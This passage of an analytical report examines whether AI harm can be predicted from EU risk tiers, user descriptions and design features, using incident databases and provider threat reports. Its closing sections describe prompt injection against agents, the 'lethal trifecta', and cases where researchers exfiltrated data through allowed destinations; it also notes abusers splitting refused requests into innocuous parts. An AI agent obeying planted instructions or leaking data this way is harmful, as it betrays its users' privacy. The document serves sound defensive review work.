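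Model providers have their own lists, such as OpenAI's list of high-stakes areas that require human review. Human review is the only condition OpenAI attaches to these areas, while the EU imposes many duties on suppliers of high-risk systems. Under both sets of rules, the developer is the first to decide whether its product is covered.

### Arguing that a system is not high-risk

A provider whose system has a use listed in Annex III can still argue that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

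1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already done.
3. It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating them automatically from their personal data, is always high-risk.

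The law firm Freshfields describes this as a self-declaration and gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) does not count a system as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. A tool that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table might therefore fall outside the high-risk tier, but one that recommends whom to interview would not.

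The provider doesn't need anyone to approve the argument before launch. It writes down its assessment, registers the system in an EU database, and gives the assessment to the authorities if they ask. The tier therefore depends partly on the provider's account of how much its system influences a decision. A regulator that sorts systems by field still has to trust or check providers' answers, as it would in any other disclosure review.

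### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The main duties for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by safety law will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

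The amendment also shortened the registration form for systems that providers claim are exempt from the high-risk tier. The original proposal would have ended this registration. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies advised against that because it would undermine accountability and public trust. Lawmakers kept the requirement, but the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows that they deleted two items from the form. In the earlier wording, published in Statewatch's *Annex II*, these were a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the countries where the system was available. A provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, so a reader of the register can learn that a provider claims its hiring tool performs "a narrow procedural task", but not the reasons for that claim.

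The amendment also expanded the Act's prohibited tier, which since 2 December 2026 has included systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as any system whose design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and whose provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. This second test does not depend on the field of use, so the ban could cover a general-purpose image generator.

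### Where recorded incidents fall

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database, places 5% of recorded incidents in the prohibited tier and 26% in the high-risk tier. A reviewer who examined only applications in those two tiers would therefore miss about 69% of recorded incidents.

Many of the remaining incidents involve deliberate abuse of tools that belong to no sensitive field. The most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos, and the largest group of incidents involves malicious actors, who mostly commit fraud, run scams or manipulate particular people.

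These percentages are not very stable. An earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, put 3% of incidents in the prohibited tier and 35% in the high-risk tier. New incidents and changes to the classifier could both have contributed to the difference. Even human coders often disagree about which tier an incident belongs in.

Lawmakers added the 2026 ban on "nudification" apps to the Act because those apps were already causing widespread harm. If a coder applied the amended Act to older incidents, many involving these apps would move into the prohibited tier, and the tiers would seem to identify harmful applications better than before. A fair test of the new tiers would therefore use only incidents that happen after the change.

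### The missing denominator

The top two tiers account for 31% of incidents. Whether that is disproportionate depends on the share of systems in those tiers, and estimates of that share vary widely.

Let *s* be the share of incidents in the top two tiers and *p* the share of deployed systems in them. The rate ratio is

RR = (s ÷ p) ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose there are 1,000 systems and 100 incidents, and 18% of the systems belong to the top tiers. Those 180 systems account for 31 incidents, or 0.172 each, while the other 820 account for 69, or 0.084 each. The rate ratio is about 2.0. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *p*, keeping *s* at 31%.

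| Share of systems in the top tiers | Where the share comes from | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | European Commission's 2021 estimate, low end | 8.5 |
| 15% | European Commission's 2021 estimate, high end | 2.5 |
| 18% | Business systems, clear cases only | 2.0 |
| 25.4% | German AI startups | 1.3 |
| 40% | Illustration | 0.7 |
| 58% | Business systems, clear and unclear cases | 0.3 |

The European Commission made its estimate before the Act was final. The business systems come from appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), for which the German organisation classified 106 examples from a public library under drafts of the law. It judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but could not decide about the other 42. The high-risk share is 18% if none of those 42 are high-risk and 58% if all are. The results differed greatly by field, with nine of the ten human-resources systems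 judged high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales judged low-risk.

The newer and larger survey, by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used a language model and human reviewers to classify 628 German AI startups from public descriptions of their products. Of the 559 it could classify, it classed 142 (25.4%) as high-risk and none as prohibited. With that high-risk share, the rate ratio is only about 1.3. It would be 1.8 with the earlier tracker's figure of 38% of incidents in the top tiers.

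The 25.4% figure probably overstates the share of uses that are high-risk, because the institute counted each startup by its riskiest use. A company with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as high-risk. The institute also ignored the four conditions under which a provider can argue that its use is not high-risk. The 628 startups had 2,451 uses, or about 3.9 each. If every high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, about 6.5% of uses would be high-risk, and the rate ratio would rise to about 6.5. The survey is therefore consistent with the field of use being either a weak or a strong predictor of harm.

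Another mismatch makes the tiers look like better predictors of harm than they are. The incident figures include prohibited systems, but the survey found none, perhaps because few companies would advertise one on their website. Excluding prohibited systems and comparing the high-risk tier with the two below it lowers the ratio at 25.4% from 1.3 to 1.1.

None of these calculations accounts for exposure. If systems in the lower tiers tend to have many more users, as popular chatbots do, adjusting for exposure would make field of use a stronger predictor. The adjustment could also make it a weaker one, since a credit-scoring or search-ranking system may affect many people who never chose to use it.

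On present evidence, nobody can say with confidence that applications in high-risk fields cause harm more often. The AI Act can't have hidden a difference by preventing harm, because its main high-risk duties were not yet in force when the recorded incidents happened. But older regulation in fields such as medicine and credit might have hidden one by keeping the number of incidents down.

### How often, and how badly

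A reviewer may still have good reason to look at high-risk fields first, because harm there can be more severe. Suppose 1,000 credit-scoring systems and 1,000 tools for writing advertisements each operate for a year. Ten of the credit systems cause harm, averaging €50,000 each, and 30 of the advertising tools do, averaging €500 each. The credit systems are a third as likely to cause harm, but they cause €500,000 of damage in total, compared with €15,000 for the advertising tools. The field of use would then be an excellent guide to which applications to review first, even though it would be a misleading guide to which ones will cause harm.

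The evidence that harm is worse in these fields is mainly individual cases. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes several from the AI Incident Database. American courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing and bail hearings. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of recipients. In Britain, voice-recognition software marked 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and human reviewers confirmed more than half of these as invalid. The government then cancelled thousands of visas.

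These cases show how much damage one system can do when an institution uses it to decide about people's liberty, care or right to stay in a country. But Hoffmann chose them to illustrate how harm happens, so they aren't evidence that the average incident in such a field is worse than the average elsewhere. Very severe harms also occur outside the high-risk fields. For example, suicides have followed conversations with chatbots, and a general-purpose chatbot would normally have only transparency obligations.

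A breakdown of severity by tier would be better evidence. MIT's tracker has ratings for both, so users can produce this breakdown by filtering on one and grouping by the other, but the result would be hard to trust. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius also does not treat a level of financial loss as equivalent to the same level of physical harm, so comparing hiring with medicine would require deciding how to weigh the two. The language model also assigns the tier from reports written after the harm, so a death could make a "high-risk" classification more likely.

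Reporting adds another bias. If journalists cover only the worst errors in credit or hiring but cover even trivial chatbot mistakes because they are funny, the recorded incidents in credit or hiring will look worse, on average, than all the incidents that occur in those fields.

### Harm the press misses

Defenders of the tiers can object that the incident test is unfair. The high-risk tier is largely about unfair decisions and other violations of rights, many of which affect people who never learn that an algorithm was involved. Deepfake fraud is a serious problem, but the list of high-risk uses was never meant to address it, and other laws already forbid it.

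The first part of this objection is well supported, because the press covers AI harm unevenly. Hoffmann suspects that the AI Incident Database under-represents harm from systems that work as intended in an unsuitable setting. In the Arkansas case, neither the agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. If journalists report harm in the top tiers half as often as harm elsewhere, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 2.6. If they report it a fifth as often, the ratio rises to 6.6.

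But fraud probably goes unreported too, since few of its victims complain. Nobody knows which kind of harm the press misses more often, so under-reporting could make the tiers look worse or better than they are.

Excluding fraud from the comparison has a more predictable effect. In the earlier version of MIT's tracker, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 329 incidents, or about 27% of the total. If none of these were in the top tiers, excluding them would raise the rate ratio from 1.8 to about 3.2, again assuming that the top tiers contain 25.4% of systems. Placing all of these incidents outside the top tiers is the most favourable assumption for the tiers, but the result suggests that field may predict accidents and unfair decisions considerably better than it predicts misuse.

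Even for quiet harms, a category can be too coarse. Starbucks scheduled staff with an algorithm that predicted store traffic, which Hoffmann says left workers with constantly changing shifts and unpredictable incomes. The appliedAI Institute for Europe suggests that a shift-planning tool might be low-risk if it relies on predicted customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. By that distinction, Starbucks' tool could have avoided the high-risk tier while causing the kind of harm to workers that the tier is meant to address.

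Asking about an application's field of use still takes little effort, and it helps a reviewer judge how much harm an error might do. The developer's answer is less useful for predicting misuse, because someone else chooses the harmful use. The developer of a video generator can truthfully write "entertainment" on the form, even if a customer later uses the product to impersonate a company's finance director.

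## Whether the users and the people affected predict harm

A question about end users, such as the one in OpenAI's review, might seem a better way to foresee misuse of that kind. But it mixes four facts:

- who can get access to the application
- who among those people intends harm
- who is vulnerable, meaning more likely than most people to come to harm, or likely to suffer more from it
- who feels the application's effects without using it

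Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, describe three cases involving children in which the answers differ widely.

| Case | Who had access | Who intended harm | Who was vulnerable | Who was harmed without using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nudification" app, Almendralejo, Spain, 2023 | The public, including school students | Students who made fake nude images of classmates | The classmates | The classmates |
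| Character.AI, a chatbot that plays personas, 2024 | The public, including a 14-year-old | Nobody, as far as is known | The 14-year-old, who died by suicide after months of conversations | Nobody directly |
| Weapons detector at a school near Baltimore, 2025 | The school | Nobody | A student | The student, whom police handcuffed after the system mistook a bag of chips for a gun |

The three developers could fairly have described their users as people who edit photos, people who enjoy role-play, and schools. A reviewer who read those descriptions would have had no warning about the person harmed in each case.

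### How much recorded harm is intentional

The MIT AI Risk Repository tags about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database as intentional. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports the types of risk behind the 1,498 incidents in MIT's export of 10 June 2026. The largest group was malicious actors, with 567 incidents (38%), followed by failures and limitations of AI systems with 314 and discrimination and toxic content with 243. The 38% is lower than the share tagged as intentional, presumably because some deliberate harms belong to other groups, such as misinformation.

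Intent seems to matter most for AI that generates text, images, audio or video. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents involving these systems. Malicious use was the most common failure, found in 198 incidents (40%). Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, was a factor in 56. Hallucination was common among systems that produce text, but malicious use was the most common failure for every other kind of output. A developer knows before launch whether a product makes video, so output type is one of the few clues about intent that a reviewer could get from a form. But Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report deepfake impersonations because they are sensational.

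Jiao and colleagues found a much lower share, naming malicious use as the main failure in 228 of 1,331 incidents involving children (17%). The share is lower partly because they recorded only one failure per incident, while Li and colleagues recorded every failure that applied.

Another part is how they coded sexual harm. In 447 of their incidents, the main harm was sexualisation or sexual exploitation of a child. They attributed 100 of these to malicious use and 138 to a "violation of contextual norms", which roughly means using or deploying AI in a way that broke expectations about safety, age or consent. Counting all 447 as malicious would have raised the intentional share from 17% to 43%, but it would have been too broad, because a chatbot can start a sexual conversation with a child without anyone intending it. The intentional share therefore depends heavily on coding rules, and Jiao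 and colleagues report that the line between improper and malicious use was among those their coders agreed on least.

The true share, whatever it is, describes harm that has already happened, so it would help a reviewer only if someone could tell before launch which applications will attract people with bad intentions.

### Who the providers caught, and how

AI companies publish threat reports about some of the people they ban. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The cases included Russian-speaking criminals developing malware, scam centres that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and people apparently linked to the Chinese government who wanted help with proposals for surveillance tools.

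OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers seven more cases: two scams, four covert influence operations, and an apparent attempt to recruit American officials and policy analysts using a consulting firm as cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar range of users: suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions, and politically motivated individuals.

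OpenAI's investigators used clues that were very different from anything on a review form:

- a lead from Meta about an account that turned out to be writing pro-Russian articles for African news sites
- AI-generated posts on social media, which in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) led to a cluster of accounts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel
- a scam text message that reached one of OpenAI's own investigators
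- an email address that somebody had used to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages
- the language of the prompts, the hours of activity, and the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location
- users' own statements, such as a request for tax advice from someone who gave their occupation as "scammer"

Some of these clues led to an investigation, while others may only have supported one that had already begun. All of them existed only because people were already using the product.

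Even a provider that can read the traffic may not recognise bad intent in a single request. OpenAI says a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating text, changing code or building a website. When their openly malicious requests were refused, the malware developers asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour over time.

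OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them. A filter that flagged every conversation of either kind could therefore perform badly. If the ratio were exactly three to one, 75 of every 100 flagged conversations would come from people trying to protect themselves, and the filter's precision would be 25%. Acting on every flag would cut off three potential victims for each scammer.

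### Cases with no application to review

All seven of the February 2026 cases ran through ordinary ChatGPT accounts, as did several later ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August the company banned multiple ChatGPT accounts over a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. The campaign around the Israeli institute also used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI exposed it the same month. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes two more operations that relied on such accounts.

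In ten of these eleven cases, OpenAI mentions no separate application that a developer could have submitted for review. The misused product was ChatGPT itself, which is intended for almost everyone.

The exception is a scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", in which one API customer worked alongside a group of ChatGPT accounts. The scammers advertised a dating service to young Indonesian men and sent those who responded to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators and automated messages then pressed them for larger and larger payments. Based mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. A reviewer could have tried the product before launch but would have found a chatbot for a dating agency, because the fraud depended on what happened after the victim moved to a messaging app.

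The count of ten out of eleven shows that a provider could review every outside application perfectly and still miss most of the operations on this list. It doesn't show that applications built on a provider's model are safer than the provider's own chatbot. ChatGPT has so many users that it would produce more cases even if its rate of misuse were lower. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are "the most notable and novel" ones and not typical misuse, and its examples include a network of fake dating apps.

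The damage a malicious user does also depends on things the provider can't see. In one of the February cases, a user connected to a Russian propaganda network generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the product, user and prompt were the same, OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the size of each account's following.

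### Whether limits on access keep people out

Developers control who can access an application more directly than they control anything else about its users. They can sell only to businesses, require a minimum age, or block particular countries. These rules are easy to record on a form, but people they exclude may still get access.

OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, for instance, yet it has banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity matched what security researchers expect of North Korean hackers. It could not confirm who ran them. The people behind the fake consulting firm claimed to be in Hong Kong but were probably in mainland China, and they used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. Banned users also come back. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024 and banned a new set of its accounts in 2025.

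Other users carry on with a different product after a refusal. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Age limits have similar gaps. Jiao and colleagues point out that services often accept whatever age a user gives, and that an app store's age rating doesn't change what a chatbot says to a child who opens the app. If a developer writes "18 and over" on a form, a reviewer learns the developer's policy but would need to ask how it checks ages to learn much about the app's users.

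Limits on access may still be useful. A limit that stopped nine out of ten casual abusers would be well worth having even if every determined criminal got past it. Threat reports describe people who got through and leave out those who gave up, and they don't compare open products with restricted ones, so they can't be used to calculate a rate ratio for access.

### Children and people in distress

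Jiao and colleagues assembled their 1,331 incidents from the OECD monitor (1,143), the AIAAIC repository (141) and the AI Incident Database (47). To qualify, an incident had to involve AI materially, affect at least one person under 18, and come with enough detail to code. Credible risks of harm counted as well as actual harm. The researchers coded each incident for one main harm to the child, one wider harm to society, and one main failure, the one closest to the harm.

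The most common harm to the child was to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, nearly all involving sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Psychological harm, including compulsive use, self-harm and worsening health, followed with 409. There were 135 incidents of harm to autonomy, such as the wrongful handcuffing near Baltimore, and 85 of physical harm.

The failures were mostly not errors by a model.

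| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, governed or designed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

This is a reason, though not a strong one, for a reviewer to ask where a product will operate and who will be there, as well as how accurate the model is. The coding of failures is not very reliable. On a sample of 150 incidents, two coders reached 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues call every finding that depends on these codes provisional.

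The researchers also warn that their figures count reported incidents, not the rate of harm among children who use AI. Sexualised images are likely to be reported, but a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot may never be. Because 86% of the incidents come from the OECD monitor, some may be duplicates that the researchers missed.

A collection made up only of incidents involving children can't show whether children are at greater risk than adults. If 18 of an app's 900,000 adult users and 12 of its 100,000 users under 18 come to serious harm in a year, the rate is 2 per 100,000 for adults and 12 per 100,000 for children, which is six times as high. A researcher who collected only the 12 cases involving children couldn't make that comparison. It seems very likely that children are more vulnerable to some products, given what psychologists know about persuasion and attachment at that age, but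 we can't tell how much more vulnerable from children's cases alone.

The evidence on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, has the same gap. Jiao and colleagues attribute 146 incidents mainly to overreliance or to "misleading anthropomorphic design", which encourages users to treat software as a person. In 49 of these, the main harm to the child was psychological. The category also covers people who trust a system's output too much, so 146 is not a count of companion chatbot cases. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many children use such products, and ideally for how long. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm has a denominator, but it pools users of all ages and all chatbots.

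The Character.AI case suggests why this kind of harm is hard to catch in a review. A tester normally checks one reply at a time, but a chatbot can help create emotional dependence over several months without ever producing a reply that breaks a rule. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating whole sessions and passing users to human help when there are signs of self-harm. A two-minute recording like those OpenAI once requested would show almost nothing about this risk, even if the developer was honest.

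Even an ordinary conversational product will reach some people in crisis if it is widely used. Its developer can know this before launch, though not which users they will be. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, another general-purpose chatbot with a million weekly users would have 1,500 such users in a given week. The share is probably lower for a coding assistant and could easily be higher for a companion app.

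### People who never used the product

Many of the people AI systems harm are not users. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorted 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database by who was harmed, allowing more than one group per incident. Members of the public appeared in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%. The paper defined the public as people going about ordinary life in ways they couldn't opt out of, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. A separate group covered people who encountered the AI because they wanted something else, such as a job.

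A reviewer can't use the 34% for vulnerable people to predict harm, because the label depends partly on the outcome. Richards and colleagues put people in this group if they were harmed because of a characteristic such as age or poverty. An elderly person whom a scammer targeted for being elderly would count, but one who was hurt in a car crash might not.

Li and colleagues found that incidents involving generative AI harmed outsiders even more often, with most harming people who had not interacted with the system. Impersonation is a typical example, because the person shown in a deepfake rarely made it. Harm to outsiders mostly came from what a user had chosen to do, while hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to users and to the organisations behind the product. Testing a model for accuracy would therefore mainly protect its users.

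In an earlier analysis that Li and colleagues contrast with their own, Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents across all kinds of AI. They found that the great majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative and older AI. That may be part of the explanation, but Richards and colleagues also looked at all kinds of AI and found harm to users in only 35% of incidents. Different definitions could explain much of the disagreement. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening tool has in one sense interacted with it, but the employer is the user. The three teams also used different sets of incidents, and two classified theirs by hand.

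A reviewer may be able to predict who a system will harm better from the organisation that deploys it than from a list of its users. Richards and colleagues found harm to users in 76% of incidents where large technology companies had both built and deployed the system. Where one organisation had built the system and another had deployed it, 37% of incidents involved a government body harming members of the public, and a third of those involved the police. Several involved ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. In Chicago, its recordings helped to keep a man in jail for nearly a year before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. The users of such a system are few, identifiable and presumably well-intentioned, so a form that covered only them would make the system look very safe.

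These figures are shares of incidents, so they indicate who is likely to be harmed if something goes wrong, not how likely it is to go wrong. Even when victims know that AI played a part, there may be nobody to hold responsible. In 9.4% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and four in five of those incidents involved deepfakes.

### What a developer can know before launch

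Of the four facts, developers can usually best describe which people other than users the product will affect, because that follows largely from what the product does. A tool that ranks job applicants affects the applicants, and a tool that removes clothes from photographs affects the people in the photographs. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't be as specific, but can at least say whether the product makes decisions about other people or depicts them.

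The developer also knows its access rules and how it will enforce them, but it cannot know who will get past them until the product is in use. It knows its intended audience and can estimate how many vulnerable people a product of that size will reach. It can learn the actual number of children or people in crisis only from registrations and conversations, and that number may change if, for example, schools adopt a product meant for offices.

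Intent is the hardest to know in advance, because a developer can't identify malicious users before they arrive and they won't identify themselves. But the developer may be able to foresee what they will try. Li and colleagues found that in only six of 499 incidents had a developer failed to anticipate a plausible use. That figure is probably too low, since news reports seldom reveal what a developer expected, and OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it hadn't expected much of the misuse it saw.

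A company may know a fact about its users and not act on it. When Snap added its My AI chatbot to Snapchat in 2023, it already had many teenage users and a record of the ages they had given. The chatbot still discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

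## Whether the system's design predicts harm

Developers should know how they built a product, even though they can't know in advance exactly who will use it. But a question about "architecture" is too vague to be very useful, because one applicant will name a model and another will draw a diagram. A reviewer would do better to ask for specific facts that there is reason to expect will help predict harm.

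| Fact about the design | How it could raise the risk of harm |
|---|---|
| Type of output | Realistic images, video and voices can impersonate people who never used the product |
| Open-endedness | Users can ask for things the developer never planned for |
| Length limits | Without a cap, one request can produce a whole misleading article |
| Access to private data | A mistake or an attack can expose the data |
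| Exposure to outside content | Strangers can hide instructions in text that the system reads |
| Power to act | A mistake or an attack can delete files, spend money or send messages |
| Model used | Some models carry out harmful requests that others refuse |

These reasons are all plausible, but so was the case for limiting length, the only feature in the table for which a provider appears to have published a result from real customers.

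### A cap on length that did little

OpenAI capped the length of its models' output because earlier influence operations had used long misleading articles written by hand, which a language model could have produced far more cheaply. In a pilot of long-form generation, apparently with a small number of customers, OpenAI found that the caps made little difference to rule-breaking. It came to believe that short posts that spread misleading content or draw attention to it could be the greater risk.

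OpenAI's reasons for capping response length were sensible, but they were based on how people worked before they had the technology. Someone who has to write everything by hand may put the effort into one persuasive article. With a model, the same person can generate a hundred short comments instead, and a cap on each response does not prevent that. The cap also hinders honest products that need longer text.

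The pilot is weaker evidence than it may sound, because OpenAI did not publish its size or say how it counted violations. Suppose it involved 20 customers, and 5% of customers normally break the rules over such a period. OpenAI would expect one violator with the cap and, if removing the cap doubled the risk, two without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If OpenAI counted violations across many thousands of outputs, the result is much stronger evidence. The customers it chose to work with may also have been unusually careful, and breaking a policy isn't the same as causing harm.

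Still, OpenAI tested the feature the right way, by changing it and observing what happened. A provider could test other restrictions the same way, and could learn more by lifting each one for a random selection of applicants.

### Images, video and voice

The type of output has the most striking incident figures of any design feature. According to MIT, systems that generate images, video or voice now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to all three combined.

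Popularity must explain part of this. Booth notes that the rise coincided with rapid improvements in the quality and accessibility of deepfakes, which allowed many more people to make them. The formula used earlier for the EU's risk tiers can show how much popularity explains. If these systems account for half of incidents and a share *p* of all AI use, the rate ratio is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

| Share of AI use | Rate ratio if half of incidents involve these systems |
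|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

Popularity alone would therefore explain the difference only if half of all AI use were generating images, video or voice. That seems unlikely, given how many people use chatbots or are subject to algorithms that rank, recommend and score. But nobody has published a figure for *p*, and any figure would depend heavily on whether the researcher counted users, outputs or people affected.

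Uneven reporting could explain much of the difference that popularity doesn't. People can often recognise a fake video of a politician as AI-generated, but a fraudulent email written by a model looks like any other email. If media generation made up 20% of use and its harms were four times as likely as others to enter the database, correcting for this would reduce the apparent rate ratio from 4 to 1. Searches for incidents may also find a larger share of the harms from these systems. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 records between February and April 2026, partly by searching news sources and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe for cases it had missed. Fact-checkers spend much of their time on fabricated images and video, so these searches presumably find many deepfakes.

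The category labels are also a problem. The most common purpose in MIT's data is "Deepfake Video Generation", but hardly any developer would describe a video generator that way on a form. The label partly describes what somebody did with the product, so it will look like a better predictor than the developer's answer on a form, which is what a reviewer would get.

Li and colleagues' findings suggest that output type is a good guide to whether harm will be deliberate, but a reviewer could learn more from a narrower question, such as whether users can upload and alter pictures of real people. In late December 2025, after an update to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, users produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and minors. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. xAI responded by restricting image generation to paying subscribers, and said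 it had blocked users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Grok could generate images before the update, so a form that recorded only its output type would not have changed. The narrower question would have been more relevant to the harm, although no one has published rates of harm for products that let users alter pictures of real people and products that don't.

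### Open-ended and single-purpose systems

OpenAI gave weight to open-endedness in 2020, but no one has published a comparison of harm rates for open-ended and constrained applications. Hoffmann found that recorded misuse involves general-purpose AI more often than specialised systems, but this could be because general-purpose systems have an enormous number of users.

People can misuse narrow products without asking them to generate anything. Hoffmann describes antisemitic groups that labelled pictures of portable ovens as baby strollers for Jewish families, so that Google's image search would show them to anyone searching for such strollers. On TikTok, trolls reported posts by creators from minority groups to trigger automatic removal. A reviewer who asked only what users can request would miss both cases, so it would help to also ask whether outsiders can influence what the system ranks,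 recommends or removes.

Open-endedness is also less relevant to malfunctions, because a program that does one thing for one kind of user can still do it badly. In Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents, the most common mechanism was an AI failure, such as an error or a biased output, which occurred in 89.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Questions about output suit a product that makes things for people to see or read, because it can cause harm without access to anyone's files or the power to act. In a July 2026 scam, advertisements used a fake likeness of the Brazilian actress Fernanda Montenegro to sell medication. The OECD's record of the scam lists the system's task as content generation and its autonomy as "no-action".

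AI agents carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, and the permissions that make an agent useful also allow a stranger to take control of it. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page it is reading as a single sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker can therefore use *prompt injection*, which means planting an instruction in a document that the agent will read.

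Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three permissions that together make data theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

The attacker needs all three: untrusted content to hold the instruction, private data to steal, and a way for the agent to send that data out.

An invented example shows why a reviewer should combine the answers. Suppose a provider has 1,000 agents. Half of them hold each of the three permissions, and holding one doesn't make an agent more or less likely to hold another. About 125 agents will then hold all three. If attackers steal data from 4% of those, there will be five thefts. A reviewer who flags every agent with access to private data will flag 500 agents to catch the five, a precision of 1%. A reviewer who flags only agents with all three permissions will catch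 the same five by flagging 125, a precision of 4%.

Chromium, Google's browser project, applies similar reasoning in its own reviews. Under *The Rule Of 2*, its security team will generally not approve a feature that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) drew on both ideas. It recommends that an agent working without supervision have no more than two of three properties within a session: it can process untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state (for example, by deleting a file or paying a deposit) or communicate externally. In Meta's example, the developer of an email assistant could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless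 a person checks the draft.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of state changes because the original rule covered only data theft. But two of Meta's three properties can be enough for harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and posts publicly can spread abuse without access to private data. Willison raised this objection in a later update, reproduced by Glama (2025), and Meta changed its description of the two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". Meta also lists agents' mistakes among the dangers its rule doesn't address.

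### Attacks and tests since 2025

Researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft against 17 products named in Willison's original post, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Later posts cover Salesforce and Notion in September 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity that November, Anthropic's Claude Cowork in January 2026 and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May.

In several of these cases, the developer had already tried to restrict where the agent could send data, but researchers found a way to get data out through a destination that was still allowed. Salesforce still trusted a web domain that had expired, Anthropic allowed traffic to its own servers, and Microsoft let its agent send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These developers could have said in good faith that their agents couldn't send data to strangers, so a reviewer needs a list of the destinations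 that remain open, including any that look harmless.

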